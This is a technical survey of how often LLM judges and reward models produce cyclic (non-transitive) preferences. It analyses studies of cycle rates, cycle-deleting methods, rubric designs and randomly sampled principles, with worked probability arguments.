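The argument that conflict between criteria produces cycles assumes that a judge's preferences on each criterion are transitive. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, tested whether this holds for language models. They asked four judges which of two summaries of a news article was better on a named criterion, using 30 articles with eight summaries each. They asked about each pair three times, and the judges had to answer "A" or "B" without explanation.

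All four judges produced cycles. The next table gives the results for coherence.

| Judge | Triples that cycle | Articles with at least one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.8% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 2.2% | 50.0% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% |

The other criteria were relevance, fluency and consistency with the article. Across all four, between 33% and 67% of articles had at least one cycle. These shares are much higher than the rates per triple mainly because each article's eight summaries form 56 triples. If 0.8% of triples cycled independently of one another, 36% of articles would contain a cycle, close to the 33.3% observed for Llama. At Mistral's rate, independent cycles would affect about 90% of articles, so Mistral's cycles must be concentrated in fewer articles.

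Gupta and Kumar call the cycles "sparse noise" in one place but deny in another that they are random noise, because a few articles, typically those whose summaries differ only subtly, account for most of the cycles. But random errors in comparing near-equal summaries would produce the same pattern. A single mistake can also create several cycles. If a judge ranks eight summaries consistently except that it prefers the worst to the best, it creates six cycles. On one article, 30.4% of Mistral's coherence triples cycled, so its verdicts there were no more consistent than coin tosses.

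Llama cycled on two thirds of the articles when it judged fluency. This also suggests noise, because almost all the summaries in this dataset are fluent and the judge had little basis for preferring one to another. The order in which the summaries were presented may also have contributed. Three calls per pair cannot be split evenly between the two orders, and Gupta and Kumar report no test that swapped them.

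These results undermine the assumption that each criterion supplies a consistent ranking. A judge's overall verdicts may cycle because its verdicts on a single criterion, such as coherence, already do. Cycle rates within one criterion are similar to those for GPT-4-Turbo's overall verdicts on AlpacaEval without ties. The comparison is rough because the judges and tasks differ, but it shows that cycles can be this common even when a judge is asked about only one criterion.

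However, a single word in a prompt may cover several qualities. A summary can be coherent because its sentences follow smoothly or because it keeps to one topic, and a judge might weigh these differently from pair to pair. A cycle in judgments of coherence alone could then come from conflict between these two qualities. Criteria with one clear measure, such as length in words, avoid this problem.

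Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) report higher cycle rates in *LFQA-HP-1M*, their paper on a dataset of 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to questions. They had three models judge overall quality and took the majority of three calls for each comparison. The cycle rate was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 Scout and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

These rates need a different benchmark. Jahan and colleagues treat a triple as testable only if the first two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B and B over C. If B wins or loses both comparisons, the third verdict cannot complete a cycle. If the rates cover only testable triples, a judge that chose at random would produce cycles in half of them, because the third verdict alone determines whether there is a cycle.

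GPT-4o had the fewest cycles and was also the least sensitive to the order of the answers. Swapping them changed its accuracy by about half a percentage point, while Gemini and Llama each lost nearly two points. Three judges are too few to establish a link, and the cycle rates are not broken down by order or by criterion.

### Several hidden rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues argue that cycles in a language model's choices often reflect several consistent rankings, and that it is a mistake to treat the cycles as noise around one ranking. This is close to the conflict explanation, but with hidden rankings instead of criteria.

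The seven models had open weights and roughly 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each of the four tasks, which ranged from jokes to the half-lives of isotopes, had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Each model compared every pair in both orders and under four prompt wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels, and answered each version repeatedly.

The researchers first tested whether a single ranking with random noise could account for the choices. Under the usual models of this kind, if A tends to beat B and B tends to beat C, A should beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. They measured how far the choices fell short of this condition and compared the result with the shortfall in choices simulated from a single noisy ranking. The real shortfall was significantly larger in nearly all cases. It remained when they analysed each wording and each order separately,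 so neither wording nor order can fully explain it.

This condition is stricter than the absence of cycles. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C 80% of the time, the choices violate the condition but contain no cycle. The simulations also assume that noise has the same shape for every item, but a model's judgments may well be noisier for some cities than for others. Efron's dice show that independent noise of different shapes can break the condition.

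The researchers then fitted the model described earlier, which draws one of up to five hidden rankings for each choice. They summarised each fit by an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if the model always draws the same ranking and 2 if it draws two rankings equally often.

| Task | Lowest effective number | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 1.00 (Gemma 4 31B) | 4.89 (DeepSeek-R1 14B) |
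| Half-lives | 1.00 (three models) | 4.48 (Qwen 2.5 14B) |
| Jokes | 1.00 (two models) | 3.49 (OLMo 3 7B) |
| City populations | 1.00 (two models) | 4.86 (OLMo 3 7B) |

Chawla and colleagues checked whether the extra rankings were just fitting noise by holding out all the choices on a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicting them from the rest. In most cases, several rankings predicted the held-out choices at least as well as one did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations.

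The two parts of the study disagree about OLMo 3 7B on half-lives. The model fell further short of the condition than any other, yet the fit found only one ranking in its choices. So something other than a mixture of rankings can cause the shortfall, and the shortfall alone is not evidence of a mixture.

In the factual tasks, cycles also come from the model's persistent errors about particular items, which Chawla and colleagues call "structured confusion." Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States, but two of the hidden rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices put it third, and the dominant one put it 41st. About 14% of the triples that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 5.7% on average.

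A judge that is persistently confused about the correctness of one response could produce a cycle similar to one caused by conflict between criteria. Like a conflict cycle, this error can remain when the comparisons are repeated and when the order of the responses is swapped. Only comparing the responses on a single criterion, such as population, can distinguish the two.

The study's relevance to judges is also limited because none of its tasks involved judging AI responses. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that noise shared between comparisons could look like the effect of several rankings, and that they have no independent evidence for the rankings they inferred. Four of the fits also failed numerical reliability checks. The study is still good evidence against a single ranking with simple noise.

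### Methods that delete cycles

Several methods assume that a cycle is an error and delete verdicts until no cycles remain. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, had judges compare ten responses to each problem. With GPT-4o as the judge, 64% of problems from the coding test HumanEval and 38% from the mathematics test MATH had at least one cycle. Ten responses form 120 triples, so either figure would result if each triple had an independent chance of less than 1% of being cyclic.

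One method adds up the verdicts of several judges and then deletes a set of preferences that removes every cycle at the lowest total weight. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method uses an approximation. It provably recovers the true order with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of judges grows, assuming that there is one true order without cycles and that each judge reverses each preference with a fixed probability below one half.

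If the cause is conflict, no such order exists, and adding judges only measures the cycle more precisely. In the earlier population, 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The method would treat the 60% majority for C over A as a mistake, delete it because it has the narrowest margin, and rank the responses A, B, C.

In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to judges' training data. They had Qwen2.5-Max compare each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever the winner changed. They then looked for groups of answers in which a chain of preferences and ties leads from any answer to any other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins, with equal wins counting as ties. They dropped every original verdict that disagreed with the new ranking, about 20% of the data.

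Yu and colleagues report a non-transitivity rate of 67.96% for Qwen2.5-Max. This is the share of answers that belong to such a group, and it is a poor measure of the share of triples that cycle. If A beats B and both tie with C, all three answers count even though they don't form a cycle. The ties here come from verdicts that changed with the order of the answers, so much of the figure may reflect sensitivity to order.

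Training a smaller judge, Qwen2.5-7B, on the filtered data made it more consistent, lowering its rate on this measure from 64.28% to 50.50%. Deleting a random 20% of the data instead had little effect. Filtering raised the judge's agreement with human preferences only from 66.5% to 67.1%, though one might expect a larger gain if most of the deleted verdicts had been plain mistakes.

Yu and colleagues name two causes of cycles. A difference may be too small for the judge to detect, or rigour, vividness and richness may conflict in the same pattern as the preferences of Condorcet's three voters. Their filter treats both cases alike. In a cycle of three caused by conflict, all the responses have the same number of wins, so the filter drops all three preferences. The data left for training a judge would contain none of those comparisons, although a majority of the criteria supported each verdict.

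Deleting cycles can still be useful when there is a correct answer. Hu and colleagues used Qwen2-72B to pick the best of ten responses, and removing the cycles raised its score from 61.0 to 68.9 on HumanEval, a coding test, but only from 31.0 to 31.2 on AlpacaEval, where most questions are open-ended. The evidence is mixed on whether cycles on coding problems are mostly errors. The larger gain on HumanEval is consistent with that, but when three smaller judges voted together, the gain was about 1.5 points on both tests. Gupta and Kumar found that a similar repair brought one judge's ranking closer to the human ranking, moved another's further away and left two unchanged.

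Other methods keep all the verdicts. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) varies the prompt to make the set of comparisons more consistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* recommends comparing every model with every other and fitting Bradley–Terry scores, because rankings based on a single opponent depend on which opponent the developer picks. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%. The scores still force the models into one order, but the original verdicts remain available to anyone looking for conflict between criteria.

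### A test that would separate the causes

None of these studies varied the order, the wording and the criteria for the same set of AI responses. A test that did so could have four steps.

1. Write sets of three responses that differ clearly on correctness, concision and style, and rank them on these criteria as Condorcet's voters did. Write matched sets with differences of similar size in which the criteria still disagree but their majority is transitive.
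2. Have the judge compare each pair on all three criteria together, half the time in each order, with varied wording and labels. With 100 independent verdicts per pair, the standard error of a preference probability is about 0.05.
3. Repeat the comparisons on each criterion alone.
4. Repeat them with one criterion left out. If the judge counts criteria, the two that remain cannot produce a cycle.

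If conflict between criteria causes the cycle, all three preference probabilities in step 2 will exceed one half in both orders, the cycle will run in the direction the criteria imply, and the rankings in step 3 will be consistent. Random error would leave at least one probability close to one half. If order is the cause, at least one pair will change its winner when the developer swaps the responses. If the judge is persistently wrong about a response, the judge's ranking on some criterion in step 3 will differ from the one the researchers built in, or will contain a cycle.

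Step 4 helps identify which rule the judge uses. A judge that applies a threshold or caps large leads can cycle on two criteria, so a cycle that remains in step 4 but disappears in step 3 is still evidence of conflict.

The matched sets help separate noise from conflict, since both can occur in the same judge. If 30% of the sets built to cycle and 5% of the matched sets produced cycles, noise would plausibly account for about 5 of the 30 percentage points and conflict for the other 25.

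## Whether rubrics make cycles rarer

A rubric lists the criteria a judge should consider, but it may not specify how to combine them. Developers use rubrics in at least four ways, and only one of these reliably rules out cycles.

| How the judge uses the rubric | Can its preferences cycle? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each response alone on each item, then adds the scores with fixed weights | No, if it scores each response only once | Each response has a single total |
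| Compares two responses on each item, then votes or averages | Yes, unless every item is pass-or-fail | The vote or average loses information about the size of each lead |
| Reads the whole rubric and gives one verdict on the pair | Yes | The judge may trade the criteria off differently in different pairs |
| Applies a rubric written for that pair | Yes | The criteria themselves differ between pairs |

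### Scoring each response alone

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the simplest arrangement, the weighted rubric reward introduced earlier, which scores a response by the share of the total weight it earns.

In Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), a 2025 training method, a judge scores each response on every item of a checklist written for the prompt, and a second language model supplies the weights that combine these scores into one reward. Rubrics as Rewards, another 2025 method, also gives each response its own reward. Preferences based on such rewards cannot cycle, however strongly the criteria conflict.

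*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* warns that turning pointwise scores into comparisons may introduce new forms of non-transitivity, depending on how fine-grained and consistent the scores are. This can happen only if the developer does more than compare stored scores.

The judge might score the responses again for every comparison. If three responses are equally good, random errors in the new scores then make every comparison a coin toss, and a quarter of such triples will cycle.

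The order of the score options in a rubric can change the score. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges tend to choose options at particular positions in the list, with some models favouring the first and others the last. A developer who shuffles the options to counter this bias should average the scores from a few shuffles and store the result, since a new shuffle for each comparison would bring back the problem of re-scoring.

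Thresholds can also make consistent scores look inconsistent. If the developer treats small score gaps as ties, A may tie with B and B with C even though C beats A. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts such patterns in its non-transitivity ratio, so a pointwise judge could have a high ratio without any cycles. A cycle would need a further rule for close scores, such as the earlier rule favouring the shorter response.

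Coarse scores don't create cycles by themselves, because exact ties are transitive. But ties are common. A rubric with weights of 2, 2 and 1 allows only six different scores, so any group of eight responses must contain at least one tie. If the developer sends tied responses to a pairwise judge, cycles can return, but only among responses with the same score, because the stored scores still settle all other comparisons.

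A judge's scores are transitive, but they may also disagree with its own direct comparisons. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had models judge six answers to each of 650 questions, both by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the answer that GPT-5-Chat scored higher also won the direct comparison 78% of the time. When all six came from the same model, this fell to 42%, although tied scores may account for some of the mismatches.

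### Comparing responses item by item

A judge can instead compare two responses directly on each item. *CriterAlign* (Li, Cvejić and colleagues, 2026) does this to predict which of two pieces of code people will prefer. For each criterion, the judge answers A, B, tie or insufficient evidence. A final judge then weighs these verdicts. Li and colleagues use a language model for this step rather than a fixed weighted sum because one large gap in correctness may matter more than several small advantages in style. *MatrixReward* describes another system, MAPLE, which combines comparisons on separate aspects while estimating each aspect's importance and each evaluator's reliability.

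Whether a vote over such verdicts can cycle depends on what the items measure. If every item is pass-or-fail, a response wins an item only when it passes and its rival fails. If A passes seven of ten items and B passes five, A wins exactly two more items than B, because the items that both pass cancel out. Counting wins therefore gives the same result as comparing totals, so the preferences cannot cycle. The same is true if the items have fixed weights. Under the additive-difference rule, the gap on each item can only be −1, 0 or 1, and any odd function is linear on those three values.

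The protection against cycles disappears when the judge asks which response satisfies an item better, because two responses can both be concise enough while one is still shorter. Three such items can rank three responses as Condorcet's voters did, and a majority vote across the items then produces a cycle.

Rating how much better one response is does not necessarily prevent cycles. The judge in *Back to Blackwell* rates each pair from 0 to 4, where 2 means that the responses are about equal. It is instructed to give a 3 whenever the first response is better but not overwhelmingly better, so a 3 covers a wide range of leads. Suppose that A leads B on correctness and style, B leads A on concision, and no lead is overwhelming. The ratings are 3, 3 and 1, which average 2.33, so A wins. If B beats C and C beats A with the same pattern of ratings, the three responses form a cycle.

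If the judge instead regarded the single opposing lead in each comparison as overwhelming, the ratings would be 3, 3 and 0. These average 2, so all three comparisons would be ties. So whether there is a cycle can depend on where the judge draws the line between "somewhat better" and "much better".

Zhang and colleagues remark in *Back to Blackwell* that combining per-item scores can lead to intransitivity. This is therefore true of pairwise ratings like these, but not of RLCF, the method they were discussing, as long as its scores and weights stay fixed. The paper also says that reducing several objectives to a single metric is a common source of intransitive preferences in general. Tversky's theorem supports a narrower claim, because a fixed weighted sum of scores also reduces several objectives to one metric, and the preferences it produces are always transitive.

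Some developers avoid choosing exact weights and accept a verdict only if every reasonable choice of weights supports it. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested such rules on HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons on four criteria, including task performance and communication style. The strictest rule picks one option over another only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each criterion is transitive, this rule cannot produce cycles, but it decided only 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons.

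A looser rule let each criterion's weight vary between 0.2 and 0.4. It decided another 756 comparisons, in all of which three criteria favoured one response and the fourth favoured the other. These extra verdicts differed from the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the strict rule. The looser rule also protects less against cycles, because, like a majority of four equal criteria, it rules out cycles of three responses but allows cycles of four.

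The HUMAINE figures also allow a rough estimate of how often item-by-item votes could cycle. A majority cycle of three responses requires the criteria to conflict in all three pairs, and they conflicted in at most 22% of the comparisons. If conflicts occurred independently, at most about 1% of triples would have one in all three pairs, and not all of those would cycle. However, conflicts probably cluster, because some sets of responses are more evenly matched than others. People who like a response overall may also rate it higher on every criterion, which would hide some conflicts. These human ratings also don't show how often a language model would find a conflict.

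### One verdict with the rubric in the prompt

Many developers put the whole rubric in the prompt and ask for a single verdict. If the rubric lists criteria without saying how to resolve conflicts between them, the judge has to decide how. Its preferences are transitive if it always makes the same trade-offs between scores, but the prompt doesn't guarantee that it will.

Pan and colleagues tested what judges do when criteria conflict. For each pair of responses, they gave six open-weight models the exact results on five pass-or-fail criteria, but not the responses themselves. They instructed the models to declare no winner if each response was better on some criterion, and not to use majority voting. All six models judged every pair correctly when the criteria didn't conflict. On 1,345 pairs with a conflict, they still picked a winner 9% to 81% of the time, depending on the model.

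The researchers then swapped the order of the two responses. Across the models, 577 choices favoured the same response in both orders, and all of them were for the response that won more criteria. When the criteria were evenly split, no model chose the same response in both orders. This suggests that models without step-by-step reasoning tend to count criteria even when told not to, although most of their choices also depended on the order.

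Counting the criteria each response won could not have produced cycles in this test, because the criteria were pass-or-fail and the response that won more of them had also passed more of them. Counting could produce cycles if a rubric's criteria were comparative, such as which response was clearer or more complete.

Models that reasoned before answering almost always followed the rule, with 2 violations in 9,720 judgments of conflicting results. But reasoning does not make up for a rule missing from the rubric. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol compared 200 pairs of actual responses on which the criteria conflicted, each in both orders, for 400 presentations. When explicitly told not to pick a winner in such conflicts, it never did. Without that rule, it picked a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases it did not state what trade-off it had made. A developer who wants to prevent cycles therefore needs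 to specify both the criteria and how the judge should combine them.

### The checklist experiment on AlpacaEval

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* directly compares prompts with and without a checklist. The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and the answers came from the three most similar models in the earlier comparison. For the checklist prompts, GPT-4-Turbo first wrote a set of yes-or-no questions for each instruction. The next table shows how many instructions had non-transitive verdicts, with the study's band for ties in the first two columns of figures and without it in the last two.

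| Prompt | Near-ties counted, no checklist | Near-ties counted, checklist | No tie band, no checklist | No tie band, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 68 | 64 | 23 | 23 |
| Reasoning first | 153 | 177 | 47 | 52 |
| Reasoning first, ties allowed | 144 | 193 | 92 | 139 |

The researchers concluded that a checklist slightly reduces non-transitivity, but the fall from 68 to 64 cases is too small to support that conclusion. If the two runs were independent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 11. The runs used the same instructions, which could make the comparison more precise, but not by enough. Even if the checklist had removed four cases and added none, a change that one-sided would happen by chance one time in eight. Without the tie band, there was no difference.

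With reasoning, the figure rose from 153 to 177 after the checklist was added. The standard error is about 16 if the runs are independent, so this rise could also be chance. Only the increases in the last row are large compared with the likely error, at about three standard errors each. They suggest that a checklist can make verdicts less consistent when the judge is allowed to declare ties.

Many of the cases in that row are probably not cycles. If the judge itself declares a tie, removing the band around one half does not turn that tie into a win. A checklist might lead the judge to declare more ties, for example because both answers satisfy every question, and this would create more non-transitive patterns involving ties.

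Near-ties may also explain why reasoning more than doubled the count in the first column, from 68 to 153. After reasoning, a model usually gives its answer a probability close to 1. If it reaches the opposite answer when the order changes, the average is close to one half, which the study counts as a tie. Without reasoning, the two probabilities are less extreme, and their average is less likely to fall inside the band. However, the count without the band also doubled, from 23 to 47, so near-ties cannot fully explain the increase.

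The researchers suggest that the checklists were too coarse to capture small differences, and that reasoning brought out the judge's own criteria, which then conflicted with the checklist. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test either. The judge also never answered the checklist questions separately, so the experiment does not show what effect that would have had.

### One rubric for every pair

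Feng and colleagues looked for a different problem, which they call situational preference. A judge may use one set of criteria to compare A with B and another to compare B with C. To prevent this, they had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for all 15 pairs of the six answers. This reduced their measure of order sensitivity by 16.1% and their measure of inconsistency across the whole set by 11.0%.

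The second measure is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It is not a cycle rate, because it can be above zero even when there are no cycles. The judge sees every pair in both orders, giving 30 verdicts per question. If the two verdicts on a pair contradict each other, no ranking can agree with both, so each such pair adds at least one to the count.

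Order sensitivity accounts for most of the measure. On the harder set of questions, where one model wrote all six answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave contradictory verdicts on 25.0% of pairs. Those pairs alone require 3.75 changes per question, out of a total of 4.08. Across the thirteen judges tested, contradictory pairs account for 89% to 98% of the total.

If three verdicts form a cycle and none depends on the order, at least one pair has to change in both orders, which takes two changes. Gemini has 0.33 changes per question remaining, so these stable cycles can occur in at most about one question in six.

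The same arithmetic undermines the case that the fixed rubric reduced cycles. If contradictory pairs make up 92% of the measure, as they do for Gemini 2.5 Pro, reducing them by 16.1% would by itself lower the total by 14.8%. The total fell by only 11.0%, so the part that order sensitivity does not explain must have grown. The same holds for any share from 89% to 98%.

That growth could occur without the rubric introducing new conflicts. A pair whose winner depends on presentation order cannot be part of a stable cycle. When a rubric makes the judge settle on one winner for such pairs, some of the newly stable verdicts may complete a cycle that noise had hidden.

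The experiment is also weak evidence for situational preference. The fixed rubric clearly made verdicts less sensitive to the order of the answers. But swapping A and B leaves the judge with the same two answers, so a change of criteria from one pair to another cannot explain why the verdict changes. A test of situational preference would need to compare how often cycles occur among stable verdicts with and without the rubric, using a similar number of stable pairs in each case.

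### Joint and separate verdicts

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang and colleagues compared a judge that considered a whole checklist at once with one that considered a single item at a time. They used 100 prompts from WildChecklists, a dataset of user requests, each with a checklist. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the responses, and Qwen3-14B judged them in pairs.

The joint judge saw the full checklist and gave one rating of how much better the first response was. The separate judge gave a rating for each item. The researchers measured how often the preferences contained a cycle of any length and how often no response beat all the others. Both problems were frequent when the judges compared many responses. Both were less common with separate judging, but neither disappeared.

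Judging items separately probably reduces cycles because a question about one item is easier to answer consistently than a question about the whole checklist. More ties on single items could also explain part of the reduction, since two responses often satisfy an item equally well and a tie cannot be a step in a cycle. But ties would also make it harder for any response to beat all the others, and separate judging made that outcome more common.

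However, the results for separate judging are averages over items. The researchers looked for cycles within each item and did not report whether cycles returned when they combined the items into one verdict. If three items rank three responses as Condorcet's voters did, the cycle rate for separate judging is 0% because no single item has a cycle, but a majority vote over the items produces one.

The combined verdict could also be more consistent than the separate ones, because averaging cancels out many of the judge's errors if they are independent across items. The measurement therefore supports separate judging to reduce noise within a criterion, but it doesn't show whether the final preferences would cycle less. One could test this with the existing item ratings by averaging them for each pair and counting the cycles among the averages.

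### A rubric written for one pair

Some systems write new criteria after seeing the two responses. *Open Rubric System* (2026) prompts a model to list the differences between the responses, grade the importance of each, and turn the important ones into criteria. Li and colleagues also generate criteria from the two responses. If their judge finds a tie on a criterion, the system replaces that criterion with up to two narrower ones that may separate the responses.

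These rubrics focus on what matters for a particular choice, but the criteria can then change from one pair to the next. Suppose three answers are equally good except that A cites a source, B gives an example and C states a limitation.

| Pair | Criterion in the rubric | Difference left out | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Cites a source | B's example | A |
| B and C | Gives an example | C's limitation | B |
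| C and A | States a limitation | A's source | C |

Each criterion is sensible, and the judge applies each correctly, but the three verdicts form a cycle. Because every criterion is pass-or-fail, applying the same criteria to every pair would have prevented this. The prompt in *Open Rubric System* asks for each criterion to be an absolute standard that does not refer to the two responses. That makes the criteria easier to reuse, but the verdicts can still form a cycle if the criteria differ from pair to pair.

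A filter for unreliable verdicts can have the same effect. Li and colleagues ask about each criterion again with the responses in the opposite order, and discard the criterion for that pair if the verdict changes. This removes evidence that may reflect only the order, but it can leave different criteria for different pairs, even if the developer started with a fixed list. In the example above, a list with all three criteria would make every pair a tie. If the filter removed B's advantage from the first pair, C's from the second and A's from the third, the result would be the same cycle.

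The full *CriterAlign* system raised a judge's accuracy from 60.4% to 66.3% on BigCodeReward, which tests agreement with human preferences between pieces of code. Part of the gain came from guidance that the system had extracted from earlier human choices. The gain is not evidence that cycles became rarer or more common, because accuracy on separate pairs does not show whether the verdicts are consistent with one another. No one seems to have published a comparison of cycle rates for rubrics written separately for each pair and rubrics written once for each prompt.

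Rubrics can also change during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses during training to find criteria that the rubric lacks. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training with only human-written rubrics. POW3R, a method that *MatrixReward* describes, keeps the same criteria but changes their weights according to how well they separate the model's current responses.

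If a training step scores all its responses with the same items and weights, the preferences within that step cannot cycle, but a cycle can still form across steps. A rubric might score A above B early in training, a revised one B above C, and a later one C above A. The model could then move from one kind of response to another and back again, even though every step ranked its responses consistently.

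A developer can keep the criteria found by comparing pairs and still avoid cycles within a step. To do this, the developer collects the criteria from all the pairs in one list, fixes their weights, and scores every response once on the whole list. In the case of the three answers that contain a source, an example and a limitation respectively, each would satisfy one of the three items, so all three would tie if the weights were equal.

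## Whether sampling principles makes cycles more common

A developer can give a judge one randomly drawn principle at a time instead of a whole rubric. Drawing the principle separately for each comparison usually makes cycles more common, because verdicts on the same responses can then follow different principles. If the developer instead draws one principle and uses it for every comparison in a group of responses, conflict between principles cannot produce a cycle within that group.

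### What existing systems draw

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced the sampling of principles in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where they trained a chatbot without human labels for harmfulness. One model wrote two responses to a prompt. A second model judged the responses using one of 16 written principles, such as choosing the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability the judge gave each response became the training label.

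The researchers drew a new principle for every comparison. They thought this made the resulting reward model more robust than using one principle throughout, though they gave no figures. They made 182,831 comparisons but only one per prompt, so the labels for any one prompt cannot contain a cycle, which requires at least three responses.

Some later judges write their own principles. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt with all the responses to it, writes a set of principles, and then scores each response from 1 to 10. All the responses in a group are therefore scored on the same sampled set of principles.

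In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a judge for creative writing that produces new principles for each pair of responses. *RightDiff* (2026) also derives its rubric from the differences between two responses. During training, the *Writing-Zero* judge compares every response in a group with one randomly chosen reference response. These comparisons cannot form a cycle, because the other responses are never compared with each other. If the judge's preferences are still cyclic, the reward depends on which response is the reference. For example, if the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, then C wins and B loses when A is the reference, but A wins and C loses when B is the reference.

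*UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) has a judge write criteria from the prompt alone, such as plot twist and atmosphere for a scary story. Every comparison on that prompt uses the same list, but the judge's preferences can still be cyclic if the criteria conflict. For each response, the method picks a random rival from the group and compares the two. In a group of eight, these pairings link three responses in a loop just under a third of the time. If the verdicts around the loop are cyclic, all three responses beat their rivals or all three lose, so they receive the same reward.

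| System | What the draw covers | Can the verdicts on one prompt cycle? |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | One comparison | No, there is only one comparison |
| Writing-Zero | One comparison | No, every comparison includes the same reference |
| UniCreative | One prompt | Yes, if the criteria conflict |
| DeepSeek-GRM | One group of responses | No, each response has a score |

The two systems that sample principles for each comparison never compare three responses with one another. Cycles become possible when a developer samples principles this way to compare every pair in a group of responses.

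### How often the labels cycle

Suppose each principle ranks the responses consistently and has a fixed chance of being drawn, which is its weight. The probability that the judge prefers A to B is then the total weight of the principles that rank A above B. A beats B more than half the time exactly when a weighted majority of principles favours A, and this majority relation can cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox.

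A single set of labels can cycle even when this majority relation does not. Let p be the probability of A over B, q of B over C, and r of C over A. If the three draws are independent, all three labels follow the cycle with probability pqr, and all three run the other way with probability (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r). The total probability of a cycle is

pqr + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − r).

| Principles | p | q | r | Majority relation | Labels that cycle |
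|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, with equal weight | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | Cycle | 33.3% |
| A, B, C and C, B, A, with equal weight | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | All tied | 25% |
| A, B, C with 90% and C, B, A with 10% | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | A, B, C | 9% |

The last row matches the earlier formula e(1 − e) for a judge with a settled ranking and a 10% error rate. Someone who saw only the labels could not tell the minority principle from random error. Eight responses to a prompt form 56 triples, so a 9% rate means about five cycles per prompt, even though one ranking holds 90% of the weight.

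A judge that counted all the principles would always cycle in the first row and never in the others. Sampling therefore hides some real cycles and adds accidental ones. With random rankings, it adds many more than it hides. Suppose there are three equally likely principles, each of which ranks three responses at random:

- In 1/9 of cases, all three comparisons draw the same principle, so there is no cycle.
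- In 2/9 of cases, they draw three different principles. Each verdict is then an independent coin toss, and a quarter of these cases cycle.
- In the remaining 6/9, one principle decides two comparisons and another decides the third. The two verdicts form a chain, such as A over B over C, one third of the time. The remaining verdict then completes a cycle half the time, so one sixth of these cases cycle.

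The total is 2/9 × 1/4 + 6/9 × 1/6 = 1/6, three times the 1/18 rate for a majority of three random criteria. With K random principles, the same reasoning gives a rate of (1 − 1/K)/4. For 16 principles that is 23.4%, while the rate for majority counting never exceeds about 8.8%.

Real principles overlap more than random ones. Bai and colleagues describe many of their 16 as quite similar. *C3AI* (2025) tests how much the choice of principle matters, using 50 hand-written examples in which one response was meant to win under a particular principle. Llama-3-8B picked that response 90.0% of the time under the matching principle and 77.1% under principles written for other questions.

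If the same rates applied to each pair in a triple with a settled ranking, labels would cycle 9% of the time with matching principles and about 18% with mismatched ones. These estimates are rough because the examples were separate pairs and some of the mismatched principles may have been irrelevant.

### Why the rate cannot exceed one third

The 33.3% rate for Condorcet's three rankings is the highest possible when every principle is transitive and each comparison draws independently from the same list. The proof starts from the fact that any ranking agrees with one or two of the steps A over B, B over C and C over A, so s = p + q + r lies between 1 and 2. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* states the same limits for choices that maximise randomly varying utilities. The rest of the proof has three steps.

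1. Multiplying out the formula for the cycle rate gives 1 − s + (pq + qr + rp).
2. For a given s, the part in brackets is largest when p, q and r are equal, which makes it s²/3. The cycle rate is therefore at most 1 − s + s²/3.
3. This expression is lowest at s = 1.5 and rises on both sides, so between 1 and 2 it is largest at the ends. At both ends it equals 1/3.

A cyclic majority also produces cyclic labels more than a quarter of the time. The rate is exactly 1/4 when p, q and r are all one half. Raising only one of them leaves the rate unchanged, but raising two or all three increases it, and in a cyclic majority all three are above one half. A triple with a rate of 25% or less therefore can't have a cyclic majority.

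A higher rate of cycles in the labels does not establish that the majority preference is cyclic. Suppose that principles with 52% of the weight rank the responses A, B, C, those with 24% rank them B, C, A, and those with the other 24% rank them C, A, B. The majority preference is A, B, C, because that ranking has more than half the weight. But if a principle is sampled independently for each comparison, the labels favor A over B with probability p = 0.76, B over C with probability q = 0.76, and C over A with probability r = 0.48, so they form a cycle 31% of the time.

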